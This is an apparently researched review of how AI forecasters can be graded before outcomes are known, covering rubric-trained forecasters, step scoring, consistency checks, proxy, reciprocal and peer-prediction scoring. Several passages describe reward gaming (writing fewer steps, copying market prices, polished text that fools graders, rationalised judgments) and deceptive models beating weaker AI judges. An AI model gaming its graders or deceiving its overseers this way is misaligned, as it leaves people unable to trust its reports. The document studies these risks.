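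Recent methods can do without human labels, which are expensive. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check a solution step by step and then judge whether the final answer was right. They rewarded the model only for its verdict, using 3,200 solutions whose answers they knew to be right or wrong. Careful checking made the verdict more reliable, so the training also improved the checking. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a maths solution, the model scored 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training, and a model trained on the human labels from 2023 scored 56.5.

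The method worked less well on tasks where AI agents search the web or operate software, raising the model's success at finding the first error from 43.7% to only 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that agents often fail by skipping a necessary action or collecting too little evidence, with no single step in the record visibly wrong.

One of their maths examples shows how much easier a checker's job can be. The problem was to calculate 0 raised to an enormous positive power. The solution used the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and gave 1 as the answer. A checker can see from the problem and solution alone that the rule is true but doesn't apply, because here 0 is the number being raised and not the power.

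By contrast, one step in the cold forecast is the claim that people may not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness. A checker can assess whether the system found relevant evidence for this claim, but it can't tell from the written reasoning whether the claim is true, or whether it should lower the probability by two points or ten. It also has no step to mark as wrong when the system leaves out something important, as Opus did when it never considered the climate summit in its forecast about the Brazilian recycling bill.

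Even if we could check reasoning perfectly, we would learn less about the outcome than we do in maths. Fan and colleagues explain this using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. In maths, knowing which steps are valid leaves almost no uncertainty about whether the answer is right. But if a flawless argument shows that an event has a 70% chance, 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain about whether it will happen.

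Training directly on step scores can go wrong even in maths. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that when a model was trained to raise its combined step scores, the scores rose but the share of answers that passed an exact check stayed flat. The step scores also tracked correctness less closely on harder problems, where many correct solutions scored badly. A model could also game the way the scores are combined. One common method multiplies them, so ten steps that each score 0.95 get 0.60 in total and twenty get 0.36, which means a model could improve its score just by writing fewer steps.

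Developers of forecasters have more reason to worry, because they often lack an exact check for comparison. In a survey of training methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

### A forecaster trained on its grades

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from November 2026 that is the most direct attempt so far to train a forecaster on process grades. The researchers started with Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and gave it a notebook. After following one line of enquiry, the model records its current probability, its evidence and the questions still open. The software then deletes the raw search results and earlier reasoning, and the model continues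 with only the question and the notebook. This design happens to help with faithfulness, because findings from one stretch of research can influence the next only through what the model wrote down.

Another AI model, GLM-5.2, grades each stretch of research separately with a rubric:

| Part of the rubric | What earns marks |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the probability, and stopping when results repeat |
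| Evidence | Using reliable, current sources about the right event, and not counting repeated reports as separate support |
| Inference | Keeping facts apart from guesses, and considering the main rival scenario |
| Probability | Having a defensible basis for the number, and changing it in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Keeping conflicts and uncertainty in the notebook, and adding nothing false |

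Each part has three criteria, which the judge scores from 0 to 2. The reward is the total divided by the maximum of 30, so part scores of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 5 give 21/30, or 0.70. The reward is instead −1 if there is a serious violation, which means inventing a fact, distorting the notebook, drifting to a different event or date, using a leaked outcome or giving invalid probabilities.

The judge works from the question, the visible searches and reasoning, and the notebook. Its instructions state that the outcome is unavailable and forbid it to guess the outcome or make its own forecast. It may accept market odds as evidence if the forecaster identifies them as such. It must not reward length, self-praise, the rubric's own vocabulary, or the mere number of searches and notebook entries. A snippet from a search page doesn't count as verified evidence, and a forecaster that keeps its probability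 the same for a good reason can still get full marks. These precautions are sensible. In the ACE accountability experiment, by contrast, people earned process points for the number of forecasts, links and clicks.

One test question was whether Airbnb's shares would reach $188 during the week of 31 August. The trained model found a daily high of $189.33 and put the chance at 98%. It later found that only prices after the market's creation counted, and that the high might have come before then. It also found a market price that implied "no" was more likely, and lowered its forecast to 45%. The question resolved "no". A judge could fairly reward this check of the dates without knowing the outcome.

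Chai and colleagues trained the model in two stages. The model first imitated examples of good notebook use, which GLM-5.2 had screened for invented facts and similar errors. It then practised on 680 questions with the rubric as its only reward. Neither stage used outcomes. The researchers tried two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which differ in how they turn rewards into changes to the model. The Brier scores were:

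| Version | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Original model, rubric training with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Original model, rubric training with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Notebook, no training | – | 0.193 |
| Notebook and examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Notebook and examples, rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Notebook and examples, rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
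| Market price | – | 0.134 |

(The Polymarket scores for rubric training without the notebook follow from the reported gaps between those versions and the market price.)

The best version also beat much larger models, including GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205. But much of its advantage on Polymarket came from the notebook, which improved the original score by 0.028, and the examples, which improved it by another 0.031. Rubric training with PPO improved it by only 0.015. On ForecastBench, rubric training accounted for most of the improvement, with a gain of 0.041.

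The table allows eight comparisons between a version with rubric training and the same version without it. Rubric training improved the score in seven, by 0.001 to 0.059, and worsened it by 0.017 in the eighth. This variation suggests that the gain depends heavily on the training algorithm and the set of questions. If two versions' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points on events with an 80% chance, MacKay's formula gives a standard error for the gap between their scores of about 0.011 on Polymarket and 0.008 on ForecastBench. The Polymarket gain with PPO could therefore be luck. The ForecastBench gain is too large to be luck if the questions are independent, but they may not be, because they all came from one round of the benchmark.

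Rubric training probably can make a forecaster more accurate, but it is less clear that better reasoning is the cause. The rubric gives marks for basing a probability on a relevant base rate, a market price or an explicit set of scenarios. A model that learned to look up the market price and stay close to it would earn those marks and improve its Brier score. On Polymarket, copying the price would have beaten every version in the table. When forecasting whether a character would say "Leprechaun" in a television episode, the model began at 4% because the word is uncommon. It moved to 95% after learning that a main character was half-leprechaun and finding a high market price, which it explicitly used. The word was spoken. Both discoveries were good reasons to change the forecast, but without a market the model would have had only the fact about the character.

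Responses also became 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, although the judge had instructions not to reward length. Extra thinking might have improved the forecasts, or the judge might have scored longer text higher anyway.

The experiment has no version trained on outcomes, so it can't show whether training on the rubric works better or worse. Chai and colleagues also don't report whether forecasts with higher rubric scores were more accurate, which users of process grades need to know.

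Chai and colleagues looked for process errors in 150 attempts by leading AI agents at 30 live Polymarket questions, and checked by hand the errors they found. Their preliminary finding was that attempts with an error picked the right side about as often as attempts without one. They conclude that outcomes are a poor way to detect bad reasoning, which is why they wanted a rubric. But the same finding implies that detecting these errors would have been a poor way to predict outcomes.

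The test was too small to be conclusive. Even if the 75 attempts in each group were independent, which attempts at the same question are not, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points at an accuracy of around 70%. Counting only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50% also misses improvements in the probability, such as a move from 90% to 70% on an event that doesn't happen.

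Chai and colleagues also offer a proof that grading each stretch of research gives a less noisy training signal than waiting for the outcome, and on average pushes the model in the same direction. The proof assumes that the grades are already accurate, meaning that the score for each stretch equals the change it produces in the expected final reward. An imperfect rubric keeps the advantage only if its errors are small compared with the noise it removes, and the researchers did not measure those errors.

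### Combining grades with outcomes

Training only on outcomes has a cost as well, because it can make explanations worse while making answers better. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, demonstrated this with reward models that compare two responses on several criteria before choosing a winner. They measured how often the model chose the right winner, how often its judgment on a single criterion was correct, and how well its criteria matched those of human reviewers:

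| Training | Right winner | Right on single criteria | Match with human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.8% | 58.6% | 30.2% |
| Examples, then rewards for the right winner | 74.9% | 54.3% | 27.4% |
| Examples, then rewards for the winner and the process | 76.7% | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Rewarding the model only for picking the right winner improved its choices but made its reasons worse. Chen and colleagues call this drift towards rationalisation, in which the model picks a winner, perhaps because of its length or style, and then adjusts its judgments on the criteria to fit. Fan and colleagues saw something similar in one of their weaker models, which kept getting better at predicting whether a solution was wrong while getting worse at finding the faulty step. A forecaster trained only on outcomes could likewise become more accurate while its rationales became less useful to a reader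 or a grader.

Chen and colleagues countered the drift with a second model that judges one criterion at a time and isn't shown which response the first model preferred. The first model earns credit when its judgments on the criteria agree with the second model's. A process grader for forecasts could likewise score each quality without access to the other scores. But it would need training, since GPT-4o's scores became unreliable when researchers asked it about one reasoning pattern at a time. Chen and colleagues also found that a small model trained to judge single criteria was more useful than an untrained one eight times its size.

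Software developers can combine both kinds of reward because tests show whether a program works. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents partly with a rubric that scores how well an agent verifies its work along the way. This gives the agent something to learn from when the test results alone don't help. Their agent solved 69.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software. An earlier version trained without the rubric solved 67.5%, but it used a weaker base model, so the difference doesn't measure the rubric's effect.

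Agrawal and colleagues use only the exact check when some of a model's attempts at a maths problem pass it and others fail. They use step scores only when every attempt fails, because the check then can't rank them. Models trained this way were more accurate than models trained on the check alone, and they gamed the scores less than models trained directly on combined step scores. A developer of forecasters could similarly use outcomes for questions that resolve within weeks and process grades for the rest. For the questions graded on process, though, the developer couldn't tell if grades were rising without any gain in accuracy.

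In ACE's accountability experiment, forecasters who were held accountable for their method did slightly worse than those who were held accountable for their results. This gives some reason to expect problems with grading people's reasoning too.

### Picking the best-graded forecast

A more cautious use of process grades is to run a forecaster several times and keep the forecast with the best grade. This doesn't change the model, so the model can't learn what earns high grades. How much this helps depends on how strongly grades correlate with accuracy.

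Measure both in standard deviations and suppose that they are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and they are related by a straight line plus noise. If the correlation is r, a forecast with grade g has an expected accuracy of r × g. Choosing the best-graded of n forecasts therefore gains

expected gain = r × (average highest grade among n forecasts)

The table uses the correlation of 0.19 that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues' markers had with the accuracy of single human forecasts, and the rough estimate of 0.10 for AI explanations. It shows the gains over picking a forecast at random, in standard deviations of accuracy:

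| Forecasts to choose from | Average highest grade | Gain if r = 0.19 | Gain if r = 0.10 | Gain if r = 0.19 but only the lowest third differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Using a perfect grader to choose among four forecasts would gain 1.03 standard deviations, so a grader with a correlation of 0.19 achieves about a fifth of the possible gain. Quadrupling the number of forecasts to 16 adds only 0.14 standard deviations to the weaker grader's gain.

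The last column is closer to what the markers did in practice, which was mainly to identify weak forecasts. It assumes that forecasts in the lowest third of grades are less accurate and that all the others are equally good on average. For the overall correlation to be 0.19, the upper two-thirds must then be 0.17 standard deviations better than the average of all forecasts. Selecting by grade can help only by avoiding the lowest third. With four forecasts, the chance that all of them fall in that third is 1 in 81, so four forecasts already give nearly all the possible gain, and running the system another 96 times adds almost nothing.

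Misleading text is also more likely to get the top grade in a large pool. Suppose one forecast in ten has a polished explanation that raises its grade by two standard deviations without improving its accuracy. A pool of four contains at least one such forecast 34% of the time, and a pool of 16 does 81% of the time. Such a forecast will often get the highest grade in its pool, but it will be no more accurate than a forecast picked at random.

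Averaging the forecasts may be better than choosing among them. Suppose four forecasts each miss the true probability by about ten percentage points, with independent errors. Each has an expected penalty of 0.01 on the Brier score. Averaging the four cuts the penalty to 0.0025. If the correlation between grade and penalty is 0.19, choosing the forecast with the best grade cuts it only to about 0.007. The real gain from averaging would be smaller, because runs of the same model share many of their errors and averaging can't remove shared errors.

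A user could combine the two methods by discarding the worst-graded forecasts and averaging the rest. In the ACE data, however, choosing individual forecasts by grade before averaging them did little to improve the result.

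## What else can be measured before the outcome is known?

A process grade depends on the text of an explanation, which a forecaster can polish without improving the forecast. Other scores use only the forecaster's answers. Some measure whether the probabilities contradict one another, and others measure how close they are to somebody else's estimates. A process grader is worth using only if it predicts accuracy better than these scores do, or improves the prediction when combined with them.

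### How a contradiction reveals an error

Suppose a forecaster gives event A a 50% chance, event B a 60% chance if A happens, and both together a 40% chance. The chance of both must equal the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30%. We can therefore tell before the outcome is known that at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

If the forecaster accepted bets at these odds, a bettor could make a guaranteed profit. The forecaster overprices the bet on both events, so the bettor sells the forecaster a $1 bet on both for $0.40. The bettor also buys two bets from the forecaster. The first costs $0.60 and pays $1 if A and B both happen, and the forecaster refunds it if A doesn't happen. The second costs $0.30 and pays $0.60 if A happens.

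| What happens | Bet on both (sold) | Bet on B given A | Bet on A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.30 | +$0.10 |
| A but not B | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | +$0.30 | +$0.10 |
| Not A | +$0.40 | $0 | −$0.30 | +$0.10 |

Economists use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss for the person who accepts them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that one exists exactly when the probabilities used to set the odds break the rules of probability.

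A contradiction also sets a minimum size for the error. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 70%, the two errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points. At best, each number is 10 points too high, which adds 0.01 to the average expected Brier score. This check can't set a maximum, because even probabilities that add up to 100% can be badly wrong.

A researcher could easily check the cold forecast this way by asking the same AI system, in separate sessions, for the chance that an effective nasal spray is in wide use by 2038 and the chance that colds halve by 2040 if one is. Answers of 30% and 40% would imply at least a 12% chance of halving, which contradicts the forecast of 7%. The check would not show which of the three numbers to change.

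### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed consistency tests for AI systems whose answers people cannot grade directly. By their measures, GPT-4 seriously violated Bayes' rule in 59% of cases, and in 11% it seriously violated the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In positions where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, doing so occasionally changed the program's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. An inconsistency proves that there is an error, but a system that makes a few such errors can still be excellent on average.

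Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. They gave several AI models groups of logically related questions, scored the answers to each group by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them, and compared each model's average score with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that models with more contradictions were less accurate.

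| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of both fits the chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of either fits the chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The multiplication rule did well on both sets of questions, so its 0.92 is probably not just the luckiest of ten results. But better models tend to do better across tasks, and error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the same models' Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Those correlations are not far below the ones for the combined consistency score.

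Andrews and Sarkar (September 2026) found a closer match in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models about 14 overlapping events in a share's next-day return, such as a small rise or any fall, across 100 combinations of share and date. Each question went to a fresh session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

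Consistency also separated the models much more sharply than Brier score did. The difference in profit was statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the difference in Brier score was clear for only 32. This sharper separation is the main attraction of consistency checks, since luck in the outcomes cannot affect them. However, some of the models may have seen the share prices in training, and a model that remembered the outcomes would be both consistent and accurate.

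Researchers can also check whether a forecaster changes its mind in a predictable direction. A rational forecaster who says 70% shouldn't expect to say 76% after more thought, because any reason to expect the increase should already be reflected in the 70%. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model's starting probability predicts the direction and size of its later change. Suppose forecasts that start at 70% end at 76% on average, and those that start at 30% end at 24%. The changes differ by 12 points and the starting forecasts by 40, so the score is 12/40, or 0.3, where zero is ideal. Most models tested moved further in the direction of their initial view, and higher Martingale scores went with worse Brier scores. But a model that never changes its mind also scores zero, and the measure could penalise a model that starts out too cautious and then corrects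 itself.

All these correlations compare different models, or different ways of running them. Like the grades on Prophet Arena, they don't show whether contradictions identify a particular model's worst forecasts.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question always passes the check on opposites, because 50% and 50% add to 100%. The same forecaster fails the multiplication rule, which requires 25% for the chance that two events both happen. Several checks are therefore much safer than one, but even a full set can't rule out confident nonsense. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

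A model can also become more consistent without learning anything about the world. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the model they studied most closely nearly stopped contradicting itself. This may be why most models on Prophet Arena did very well on two simple consistency measures, as Yang and colleagues found. Those measures therefore did little to distinguish the models. Contradictions are easier to find when each question is asked separately, and irrelevant remarks expose more of them. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the prompt increased them significantly.

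Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, which reduced serious inconsistencies between its answers to the two from 11% to 3%. But serious inconsistencies between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 13% to 17%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects its own contradictions and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

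Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, examined why corrections so often disappoint. They took forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search and had it answer related questions too, such as the opposite event and stricter or looser versions of the original. They then compared several ways of reconciling the answers, using 1,587 questions from ForecastBench:

| Method | Improvement in Brier score | Contradictions removed |
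|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile answers, with the reasoning traces | 9.3% | 86% |
| Same method without the traces | 2.7% | – |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | 6.6% | 42% |
| Closest consistent set of numbers | 2.8% | 100% |
| Language model without special training | −4.0% | 100% |

(The last column covers sets of answers that should add up to 100%.)

The "closest consistent set" is the same kind of correction as the coherentization that helped the British analysts. It guarantees a better total score across the related questions, but the forecast for the original question can get worse. The untrained language model removed every contradiction and still made the forecasts less accurate.

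The gap between 9.3% and 2.7% is encouraging for process grading because it suggests that reasoning traces contain information about accuracy that the probabilities lack. But Yuan and colleagues trained their model partly on outcomes and didn't ask it to grade anything. The traces may have helped mainly because they gave the model facts from several searches, not because it could recognise sound reasoning.

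### Scoring against a trusted estimate

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers only with each other. Another approach is to replace the missing outcome with the best available estimate of the probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this is fair. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the estimate, or proxy. If f is the forecast, p is the true probability, and the proxy has an average error of b and a variance of v, then

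expected proxy score = (f − p − b)² + v

When the proxy is unbiased, b is zero and a forecaster scores best by stating the true probability, as with the Brier score. The proxy can be wrong on every question as long as its errors average to zero.

A good proxy can be much less noisy than an outcome. An unbiased proxy that typically misses by ten percentage points has a variance v of 0.01, compared with 0.21 for an outcome. With that proxy, telling apart the earlier forecasters who said 0.7 and 0.9 takes only four questions instead of 84.

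Witkowski and colleagues took the crowd's average forecast in the Good Judgment Project as their proxy and made it more extreme, turning 70% into 84%. They did this because forecasters often have different pieces of evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Two people who each see a different flip land heads should each give the next flip a 68% chance of heads, while someone who knew about both flips should say 76%. If the two people had watched the same flip, 68% would be right. AI forecasters that read the same news are more like two people who watched the same flip.

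The researchers tested the proxy on 210 pairs of forecasters. They picked the better forecaster in each pair using either the proxy or the outcomes on up to 30 questions, then checked the choice against outcomes on 30 others. After allowing for luck in the check, they estimated that with 30 questions they picked correctly 73% of the time using the proxy and 82% using outcomes. The proxy did slightly better than outcomes with four questions or fewer but worse with more, as one would expect if the crowd's estimate was somewhat biased.

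The proxy can also score a forecaster on current questions. On the same 30 questions, it agreed with the eventual winner 71% of the time, which was as good as using the outcomes of 30 other questions. For new forecasters who answer the same questions as an existing crowd, the proxy is therefore a serious alternative to past accuracy, which was the best guide to a forecaster in the comparison with the markers.

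*AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post by a hobbyist who builds forecasting bots, recommends using the crowd's forecast as a target for quick experiments. It estimates that a bot that matched the crowd perfectly would rank in the top 5% of individuals. But a bot that learned only to match the crowd could never beat it, and might just look up the crowd's forecast. The post also suggests checking forecasts against partial results, though few questions have useful ones. For example, if a model predicts 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year and 10,000 occur in the first month, the forecast was probably too low.

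### Predicting the other panel

A question about 2040 may have no market or crowd forecast to serve as a proxy for the outcome, but reciprocal scoring creates a proxy. The organiser divides good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If people expect the other group to work hard and report honestly, their best strategy is to work out the most likely answer themselves.

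Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, compared this incentive with ordinary scoring in a randomised experiment. They asked 1,284 people ten questions about events less than a month away, such as the weather and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on outcomes. Another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no accuracy incentive. The table shows the median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

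| Group | Error in best estimate | Error in full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No accuracy incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Scoring people on how closely they matched the panel motivated them almost as well as scoring them on outcomes, although slightly less well when the researchers considered the full range of estimates. This is good evidence about incentives, but it doesn't directly show that people with better reciprocal scores were more accurate, which someone choosing among existing forecasts would need to know.

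The method can also reward an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all find 100 million in a quick search, or all reach 500 million after serious work. If they are rewarded for matching one another, nobody gains in any of these cases by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues suggest including forecasters whom everyone expects to work hard. Copies of one AI model present a harder problem, because they may agree without any effort or deliberate strategy.

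A forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language may be tempted to ignore it, expecting the other panel to have missed it. But if the other panel has 50 people and each has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This calculation fails if they all use the same search engine, because their chances of finding the article are then no longer independent.

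### Peer prediction

Peer prediction needs no trusted panel. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), people answer a question and predict how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted, for example if 30% say "yes" when the group expected 20%. The theory assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and treat their own opinions as evidence about what others think. Under those assumptions, honest answers have the highest expected score when everyone else is honest.

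*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts the idea to AI. One model's answer earns credit if reading it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. If it raises the predicted probability of the third model's answer from 20% to 40%, for example, it scores log 2, or about 0.69. The paper proves that honesty is a stable strategy when the models share the same starting beliefs, and approximately stable when those beliefs differ but the pool of models is large and varied.

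In their experiments, AI judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, so process graders may also be unreliable against larger deceptive models. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Training on a signal from a small model also restored most of the truthfulness of a larger model that the researchers had trained to deceive. However, a model that honestly states what it believes may still be wrong in its forecast.

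### When everyone makes the same mistake

Karger and colleagues' second study shows how agreement can mislead. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without various policies. Although the teams worked separately, their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But both teams' forecasts of total deaths were too low. The median forecast across the teams was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

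Reciprocal scoring would have ranked a forecaster who said 379,000 for 2020 below one who said 280,000. Proxy scoring has the same weakness. Suppose a panel tends to give an 85% probability to events that happen 70% of the time. Proxy scoring will then favour a forecaster who says 90% over one who correctly says 70%. Asking more questions would eventually correct this ranking if the forecasts were scored against real outcomes, but with proxy scoring it only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

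Peer prediction doesn't protect against shared errors either. If several models misread the same news report, each model's mistake helps predict the others' mistakes. The 7% forecast for colds was close to the other two, so it would get an excellent agreement score whether the true chance was 7% or 1%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless make a reasonable case in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for using reciprocal scoring on long-range questions, which would otherwise usually go unscored. They also suggest using it to judge how insightful an explanation is. That would make it a kind of process grade, with the same risk that both panels value the wrong qualities.

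### What a process grader has to beat

| Score | What it needs | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Separate answers to related questions | Errors that fit together | Give empty answers that always add up |
| Proxy scoring | An unbiased estimate | Errors in the estimate | Copy the estimate |
| Reciprocal scoring | Two independent panels of good forecasters | Errors that both panels share | Give the obvious answer, or collude |
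| Peer prediction | Many answers and similar starting beliefs | Honest mistakes that many share | Coordinate the answers |
| Process grades | An explanation and a tested grader | Omissions, and reasons nobody wrote down | Write what the rubric rewards |

Consistency checks are the hardest of these to dismiss for AI, because a system can answer dozens of related questions and a fixed calculation can find contradictions among the answers. Proxy scores are probably the strongest alternative when a liquid market or a skilled crowd already exists. They have much less of an advantage on a question such as the future rate of colds, where the only available panel may be a few similar AI systems.

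A process grader could be most useful when a forecaster disagrees with everyone else. On Brazil's recycling bill, scoring forecasts by their agreement with Opus would have penalized the better one, and both could have passed every consistency check. A grader would have had to read the explanations to see that only one forecaster had considered the climate summit.

We don't yet know whether graders can reliably tell a well-informed outlier from an ordinary mistake, which is a question of incremental validity. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues didn't test whether their markers distinguish the two.

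## Do results on short questions carry over to long ones?

Nearly all the evidence linking reasoning to accuracy, including the ACE tournament and the tests of the Explanation Quality Markers, comes from questions that resolved within months. The forecast about colds has a horizon of 14 years. Findings from the short questions will apply to it only if the same skills matter, the available evidence stays informative for that long, and the world does not change fundamentally.

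Some skills that help with short questions matter little for long forecasts. When a question closes in ten weeks, a forecaster gains by watching the deadline and reacting to news, and attention to timing had one of the largest weights in the markers' forecaster-level grade. These habits help little with a first forecast about 2040, which depends more on working out how small yearly risks build up, a skill that ten-week questions hardly test.

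Evidence also goes stale. Imagine a country with two parties, where power has the same chance q of changing hands each year. Someone who knows which party governs today can calculate the chance that it will be governing in T years:

chance = ½ + ½(1 − 2q)^T

The table compares this informed forecaster with someone who always says 50%.

| Chance of a change each year | Horizon | Informed forecast | Advantage in expected Brier score |
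|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 90% | 0.160 |
| 10% | 5 years | 66% | 0.027 |
| 10% | 15 years | 52% | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 25 years | 80% | 0.091 |

If a country's government has a 10% chance of changing each year, knowing who governs today is almost no help in predicting who will govern in 15 years. Even if a grader could pick out the informed forecaster every time, the grades would barely correlate with accuracy. But a process that changes slowly enough stays predictable for decades, so the number of years alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

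The calculation also assumes that q stays fixed. After a revolution the old rate no longer applies, so having learned it well is no advantage.

### Why few long-range forecasts have scores

An obvious test is to check old long-range forecasts against what happened. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in 2019, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why his attempt revealed so little.

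Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" meant. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that researchers found disagreed, and one counted from age 15. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so their forecasts can't be given Brier scores. There was usually no simple forecast to compare against, such as a continued trend, to show whether the questions were easy. Many organisers seem to have had no plan to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

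Muehlhauser found no study that avoided these problems and scored a large, varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of them, but most of its forecasts were for only one to six months ahead.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The best direct evidence comes from long-range forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to a larger project. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

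Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, backed by a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. The researchers classed 15 people as experts on nuclear weapons and nine as experts on borders, based on their careers and publications. The table averages the results over the three horizons:

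| | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Calibration error | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Resolution, or skill at telling cases apart (higher is better) | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.038 |

The nuclear experts did better than the others, mainly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. Border experts had no advantage. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators on the study, adds that the nuclear experts' lead grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. For pairs of countries where only one had gone nuclear within 25 years, the experts gave that country the higher probability about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for non-experts.

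So accuracy over 25 years is possible, but the nuclear result rests on the only three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, India, Pakistan and North Korea. India had already exploded a device in 1974 and the other two had weapons programmes, so a specialist had good reason to rate all three among the most likely. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate evidence, although many concern the same country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that the period was calm.

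Brier scores got worse as the forecast horizon lengthened, 2.5 times faster for questions about borders than for questions about nuclear weapons. Some of this would happen without any loss of skill, because more questions resolve "yes" over longer periods. Of the 42 nuclear questions, one had resolved "yes" after 5 years, four after 10 and five after 25. A forecaster who always gave the true overall frequency would therefore have scored 0.02 at 5 years and a worse 0.10 at 25, so raw Brier scores at different horizons are not comparable.

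The study did test one skill that short questions miss. If an event has the same independent chance f in each of T periods, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose by less than a constant risk implies, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. A grader could check this before any outcome is known, although a forecaster who expects the risk to fall has a good reason to forecast a smaller rise.

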